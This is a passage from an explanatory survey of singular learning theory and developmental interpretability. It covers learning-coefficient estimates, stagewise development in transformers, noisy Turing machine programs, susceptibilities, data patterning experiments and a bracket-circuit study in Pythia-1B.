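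Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged they had not shown that changes in λ cause changes in structure. They gave the published version a more careful title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), and described the finding in its abstract as "suggestive evidence" of a link.

### What counts as a phase transition

When the founders announced Timaeus in October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks beyond toy models. The commenter argued that an S-shaped loss curve is not enough evidence, because one can appear whenever a task needs several parts that are of little use without one another. The commenter thought induction heads probably formed this way.

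A loss curve can look like a transition even when the loss surface stays the same throughout and no posterior is involved. Suppose that a model has to produce the number 1 as the product of two weights, a and b, which both start at 0.01. Training changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other, so at first both barely move. As they grow they speed each other up, and the loss, (1 − ab)², stays close to 1 for a long time before it falls rapidly to zero.

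Murfet replied that there are two kinds of transition, Bayesian and dynamical. Bayesian transitions are phase transitions in the physicist's sense. In a dynamical transition, which dynamical systems theory studies, a training run moves from near one critical point to another. He agreed that the link between the two kinds is not obvious. The founders had conceded the same in July, when they noted that physics has no phase transitions for a single particle, and a training run resembles a single particle more than a gas. They conjectured a link because the shape of the loss surface governs both.

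Murfet also offered a test for Bayesian transitions. If training moves a network to a solution with a lower loss and a higher λ, a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions should exist, at least for large n. Researchers can check whether λ rose by estimating it before and after the move. Murfet thought that Bayesian transitions in larger networks were not yet established, but that one could be reasonably confident of finding them.

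If the loss falls while λ rises, the posterior crosses from one solution to the other at some number of examples, but the test does not show that gradient descent made the move for the same reason or at a corresponding time. The product of two weights could pass this test even if its S-shaped curve came entirely from the way the weights speed each other up.

The stages in which λ falls are harder to explain this way. If both the loss and λ fall, then considering only the two main terms of the free energy, the later solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, so there is no crossing for the training stage to correspond to. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that existing theories do not account for these stages. They noted that a fall in λ at constant loss would still lower the free energy, and suggested that the collapse of many weights to zero explains part of the fall in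 λ in the regression model.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, examined a case of this kind. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new data well only much later. The dataset stays the same, so the change cannot be a Bayesian transition driven by more examples. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in small networks that learn modular addition, and described grokking as a move from a solution that memorises to one that generalises and has a lower λ. In their experiments, the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalisation. Their claim is narrower than the founders' conjecture and easier to defend, because they use the theory only to say which solution is statistically preferable and leave the timing of the move to the dynamics of training.

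In early 2024 Timaeus reported that the transitions in its small transformers were consistent with Bayesian ones but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and its founders began to call them "developmental stages" instead. This weakens Wentworth's argument, which depended on sudden change, because a slow stage leaves time to extrapolate if somebody is measuring the right thing.

Murfet told Filan in 2024 that it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions were relevant to very large models. Early results for GPT-2 Small, with 160 million parameters by his count, showed stages similar to those in the three-million-parameter model. He suspected that a large model learns so many things at once that its overall loss never levels off. While one structure forms, another part of the network may be steadily memorising the names of American presidents. Most transitions would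 then involve only some of the weights or some of the data. His group had begun to estimate λ for one part of a network with all other weights frozen. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to follow how individual attention heads specialise.

### How accurate the estimates are

Murfet also told Filan that his group had "basically no idea" whether its estimates were accurate for language models. He trusted changes in the estimates more than their absolute values, and was surprised that a sampler as crude as SGLD worked even for deep linear networks.

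In *From Global to Local*, first posted in July 2025, Hitchcock and Hoogland explain why he had reason to be surprised. Proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution generally assume that the gradient of the loss does not grow too quickly far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails with two or more layers. No existing theorem explains why the local estimates are still accurate.

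Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compared five samplers experimentally on deep linear networks whose learning coefficients are known. They also corrected a weakness in the earlier test, which had compared each estimate with the smallest λ of any solution, even though the true value at the point being tested could be higher. They tested networks of up to about 100 million parameters at the most degenerate solutions, but only up to about 10,000 at more typical ones, because the exact calculation there takes so much computation.

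The best sampler was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight according to the size of recent gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of settings than plain SGLD, and it failed visibly when its steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate for typical solutions but consistently too low for the most degenerate ones. Hoogland and colleagues had used SGLD in their study of stages, so if the same bias exists in transformers, it would exaggerate the falls in λ that they reported. These results come only from deep linear networks, though, and for a real language model Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare only how consistent the samplers were.

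### Prediction before the event

To stop a dangerous capability from forming, developers would need to recognise a transition before it was complete. In the discussion of the 2023 agenda, a reader asked Murfet whether he expected to see one coming. He answered that ordinary performance measures lag behind transitions, and that in the toy model λ seemed to show a transition under way earlier than those measures did. He did not know whether this would be early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

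Nobody has yet passed that test, as no one has used λ to predict a transition before it occurred. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the match between λ and known events in training the central empirical result of developmental interpretability. But they describe the evidence as "largely retrospective", because researchers detect the transitions and match them to events only after training has finished.

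According to Barez and colleagues, the operators of a working system would have to choose a quantity to monitor, set its acceptable range in advance, intervene in training when it left that range, and then check that the unwanted capability had not returned. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, mostly with other measurements and methods, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

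## Whether the geometry of the loss reveals how a program works

The 2021 paper and developmental interpretability both assume that the shape of the loss around a solution reflects how the solution works. Neural networks are poorly suited to testing this because nobody has a complete account of what a trained network does internally. A Turing machine's program is readable, so Murfet and his colleagues returned to the noisy Turing machines from the 2021 paper to compare programs with the shape of the loss around them.

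### Misread instructions

As the universal machine runs a noisy program, it reads each entry on its description tape many times and can misread it differently each time. Murfet and Troiani call the pattern of misreadings in a run an error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes. Let i stand for one entry together with one wrong value for it. For a program that solves the problem, the influence function gᵢ(x) is the number of ways a single misreading of type i changes the answer on input x.

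Let wᵢ be the probability of a misreading of type i. When these probabilities are small, the chance of a wrong answer on x is roughly the sum of gᵢ(x)wᵢ over all i. Murfet and Troiani square the chance of a wrong answer and average it over the inputs, which gives a polynomial H. Near a correct program, the height of the loss above its minimum stays between two constant multiples of H, so both functions have the same λ and the same directions of zero curvature. Squaring the sum produces the products wᵢwⱼ, and it follows that at the correct program

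½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. The left side describes the curvature of H. The right side is a fact about the program, namely how far two kinds of misreading spoil the answers to the same inputs.

Two entries of detectA, the program that looks for an A, show how correlated errors flatten the loss. Murfet and Troiani run the natural machine for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, all equally likely. On BA, the machine should move right past the B and then accept when it reads the A. It can get BA wrong if it misreads "right" as "left" in the first instruction or "accept" as "reject" in the second, and neither mistake affects any other string. If the mistakes have probabilities w₁ and w₂, H is therefore approximately (w₁ + w₂)²/6, which does not change when one probability rises and the other falls by the same amount. If the two mistakes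 affected different strings, H would be about (w₁² + w₂²)/6, which has no flat direction.

However, as Murfet and Troiani note, both probabilities are zero at the correct program and cannot go below it, so the flat direction leads out of the space of noisy machines. Where both probabilities are positive, the region with H below ε is a triangle whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, as does the area of the quarter-disc for independent errors. With only these two entries free to vary, λ is therefore 1 in either case. The correlation affects the curvature, but it doesn't make the solution simpler as measured by λ, which is the measure relevant to the posterior.

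λ can fall when single misreadings do no harm. Suppose that a program still gives the right answer after any C misreadings from a chosen set of d types. A wrong answer then takes at least C + 1 of them, H starts at degree 2(C + 1), and if noise is confined to that set,

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

A program that can correct one error thus has a bound of d/4 instead of the usual d/2. The set has to leave out errors in the last state that the machine writes, because no later step can repair them, so the result gives no bound for the full space of noisy machines.

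For detectA, 24 of the 30 possible misreadings never change an answer on their own, so λ is at most 6 when only those 24 can occur. The other six are:

| Symbol and state | Misreading | Strings it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | "accept" for "reject" | B |
| A, reject | "reject" for "accept" | BA |
| A, accept | "reject" for "accept" | A, AB, AA |
| B, reject | "accept" for "reject" | B, BA, BB |
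| B, reject | "stay" for "right" | BA |
| B, reject | "left" for "right" | BA |

Three of these spoil only BA and together add one curved direction, so H curves in just four of the 30 directions. The instruction for reading an A in the accept state has its own curved direction, because it is the only one whose misreading can spoil a string that starts with A. A similar pattern appears when a program handles two kinds of input with separate sets of instructions. No input is sensitive to misreadings from both sets, so gᵢgⱼ is always zero when i and j come from different sets, and the matrix of second derivatives has a block of zeros.

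### Structural Bayesianism

Two programs that give the same answers have the same loss on every dataset, so the one with the lower λ gains posterior weight as examples accumulate. If their values of λ differ by ½, 10,000 examples shift the odds by a factor of about 100, ignoring smaller terms. Murfet and Troiani draw a general view from this, which they call structural Bayesianism. They argue that the posterior depends on how a program computes its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves, and can therefore carry information about the program's internal structure.

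Their worked example does not show such a preference. They compare the natural detectA machine with the one found in the 2021 experiments, but only at one entry, where both have the same curvature. Even a clear preference would not be enough to infer a program's structure from λ, because λ is a single number that many mechanisms could share.

The geometry also depends on the universal machine. One could build a universal machine that recognises part of a program, skips it, and takes the answer from a built-in table. Misreadings in the skipped part would then have no effect, so the loss would no longer reflect that part's structure. Murfet and Troiani accept this because they think internal structure belongs to the process of running a program and not to its text. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant, and they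 know of no comparable guarantee for the geometry.

"Internal structure" has no general definition, so nobody can precisely state or prove that the geometry captures all of it. Researchers can instead define particular kinds of structure and check whether each one shows up in the geometry.

### A census of small automata

Snikkers and colleagues did this for two kinds of structure, mostly while three of the four were at Timaeus. Their task is to accept strings of A's and B's that contain an A, and strings of 0's and 1's that contain a 0. They used deterministic finite automata, which here are Turing machines that only move right and never change the tape, so a program is a table of next states. Each of the table's 15 entries can be any of five states (start, accept, reject and two spares), which gives about 30.5 billion tables. Of these, 18,980,499 are correct on all 28 test strings, which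 have one to three letters. Many differ only in entries that no test string uses. Setting those entries to a default left 38,019 automata, which agree on the test strings but not necessarily on longer ones.

To look inside these automata they used susceptibilities, which measure how one part of a model responds to a change in the data. Choose a table entry C and an input x. Let φ_C be the loss when only C varies and every other entry keeps its correct value. Now make x slightly more common in the data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ_C changes, up to a constant factor, and it equals

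χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓₓ − L),

where ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over noisy machines drawn from the posterior. This second form lets researchers estimate the response by sampling, without changing the data. Each automaton gets a matrix with 28 rows, for the inputs, and 15 columns, for the entries.

An automaton has separate paths if, after the start state, accepted strings visit one set of states and rejected strings visit another. Snikkers and colleagues proved that the block of the matrix with rows for accepted strings and columns for states on the rejecting side has rank at most 2, so every column in it is a weighted sum of the same two columns. An accepted string never reaches those states, so changing one of their entries alone cannot affect the loss on that string. The covariance is then the average loss on x times a number that depends only on C, plus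 another number that depends only on C. The same argument applies to rejected strings and states on the accepting side.

The estimated matrices obeyed the bound for every automaton with separate paths, as the theorem requires. Every automaton without separate paths broke it, however the states were divided, with no exceptions among the 38,019. This converse has been observed but not proved. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the violations, because where a block broke the bound, its third singular value (the strength of its third independent pattern) was typically about half the largest. When the team analysed the matrices without specifying any division of states, the direction in which they varied most correlated with the amount of overlap between accepting and rejecting paths, at 0.97 in absolute value.

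The other theorem concerns symmetry. Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 does not change the task. For some automata, this swap also leaves the table unchanged, either alone or together with a swap of the two spare states. The corresponding rearrangement of rows and columns then leaves the automaton's susceptibility matrix unchanged. The proof requires a universal machine whose noisy runs do not depend on the order of the rows on its description tape. The 2021 machine does not meet this condition, so Snikkers and colleagues designed one that does.

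Their large experiment nevertheless used the 2021 machine, and the predicted symmetries appeared approximately. When they repeated the main measurements on the new machine, the results were almost the same. On the new machine, the median departure from symmetry under the alphabet swap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 for automata whose runs respect the swap and 0.183 for the rest. This gives some reassurance that the results don't depend on the choice of universal machine, though both machines work through the table row by row and resemble each other much more than either resembles a machine with built-in answers.

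These results are good evidence for the claim in a case where the right answer is known. But the programs had 15 entries, and the researchers had defined the two structures beforehand. A susceptibility also uses the loss on each input separately, which provides far more information than λ or the shape of the average loss alone.

### From programs to networks

None of these theorems covers neural networks. Extending the argument to them requires the further hypothesis that deep learning is a kind of program synthesis, in which training searches a continuous space and finds something like an algorithm. Murfet and Troiani treat this extension as a possibility to investigate. Networks avoid one of the difficulties above, since nobody has to choose a universal machine when the architecture already determines how the weights produce an output.

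Susceptibilities can be measured without settling the hypothesis. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads and the inputs are tokens in context. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes earlier measurements by Garrett Baker and colleagues on the 16 heads of the three-million-parameter model whose stages of training Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. The second-largest pattern of variation connected repeated phrases in the text with the heads of the induction circuit. The match was imperfect, because the pattern in the text also involved word endings and the pattern in the heads contrasted the circuit with the rest of the model. Andrew Gordon and colleagues later grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter model. Half of the groups matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations of a related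 70-million-parameter model.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to work out how to change the data to produce a desired change in the measured structure, a procedure they call patterning. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by dμ = χ dh. Given the desired dμ, they solve this equation for the smallest dh using the pseudoinverse of χ.

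They first applied it to the induction circuit. They used the susceptibilities to select tokens, multiplied the weight of those tokens in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4 they formed earlier and more strongly, and models trained at 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or sometimes two. One would expect much of this from any method that finds the text on which induction helps, since a circuit is unlikely to form if the model is never trained to predict the patterns it handles.

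Their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, used small transformers trained to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Li and colleagues had found that models trained separately on such data cluster around these two rules, which also modestly supports the idea that networks learn algorithms. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

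When two rules have equal training loss, the theory predicts that models will tend to learn the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models to look for examples that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ more for nesting. Wang and Murfet added more of these strings to the data and trained 100 new models. All 100 learned to count, so mean accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004. Both rules classify the added strings correctly, so the shift to counting was not caused by nesting being less accurate on them.

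They also tried to push models towards nesting, with strings whose counts were almost equal and whose closing brackets tended to come too early. Accuracy rose to 0.497, but the strings did not raise λ for counting as intended. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The outcome is still consistent with the theory that solutions with lower λ are favoured, but the susceptibilities did not correctly predict how the data would change λ. Both experiments also assume that gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior.

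Patterning resembles the 2021 proposal to change the programming language, since both change λ to try to influence which solution a search finds. Wang and Murfet, however, keep the network as it is and change the data to alter the difference in λ between two solutions. This allows a more specific aim than a new language, which would affect every program at once. For example, the aim could be to choose between two rules that look identical on the available tests. But in the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet needed trained examples of both rules before they could work out what to change.

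### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the claim on a larger scale in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 saved checkpoints from its training, supplies the right closing bracket. They first identified a circuit without using geometry, by removing or altering parts of the model and observing the effect. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing the signal that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size left it near 60%.

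If the geometry of the loss reflects how a program works, components that matter more should also be more tightly constrained. This was broadly true at the final checkpoint, where each component's estimated learning coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing it.

The results over the course of training were less favourable. The Fisher trace, which measures a component's total curvature, changed along with the effect of removing the component, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step. But this was mostly a trend across the whole model, since a component's curvature correlated almost as well (0.50) with the typical removal effect for all components. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what λ measures, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in the removal effect for the 118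 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which adds nothing to the count. The count would therefore have missed most of the bracket circuit's growth.

Ji and colleagues' measurements also raise a problem for earlier estimates of λ in models of this size. At standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they kept the samples where predictions stayed nearly the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next term in the expansion typically added about 0.03%. The count of constrained directions also kept growing as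 they lowered the temperature, so it gave no definite value of λ.

The study covers one model and one artificial task. On natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation at the final checkpoint was 0.16, compared with 0.64 on the artificial task.
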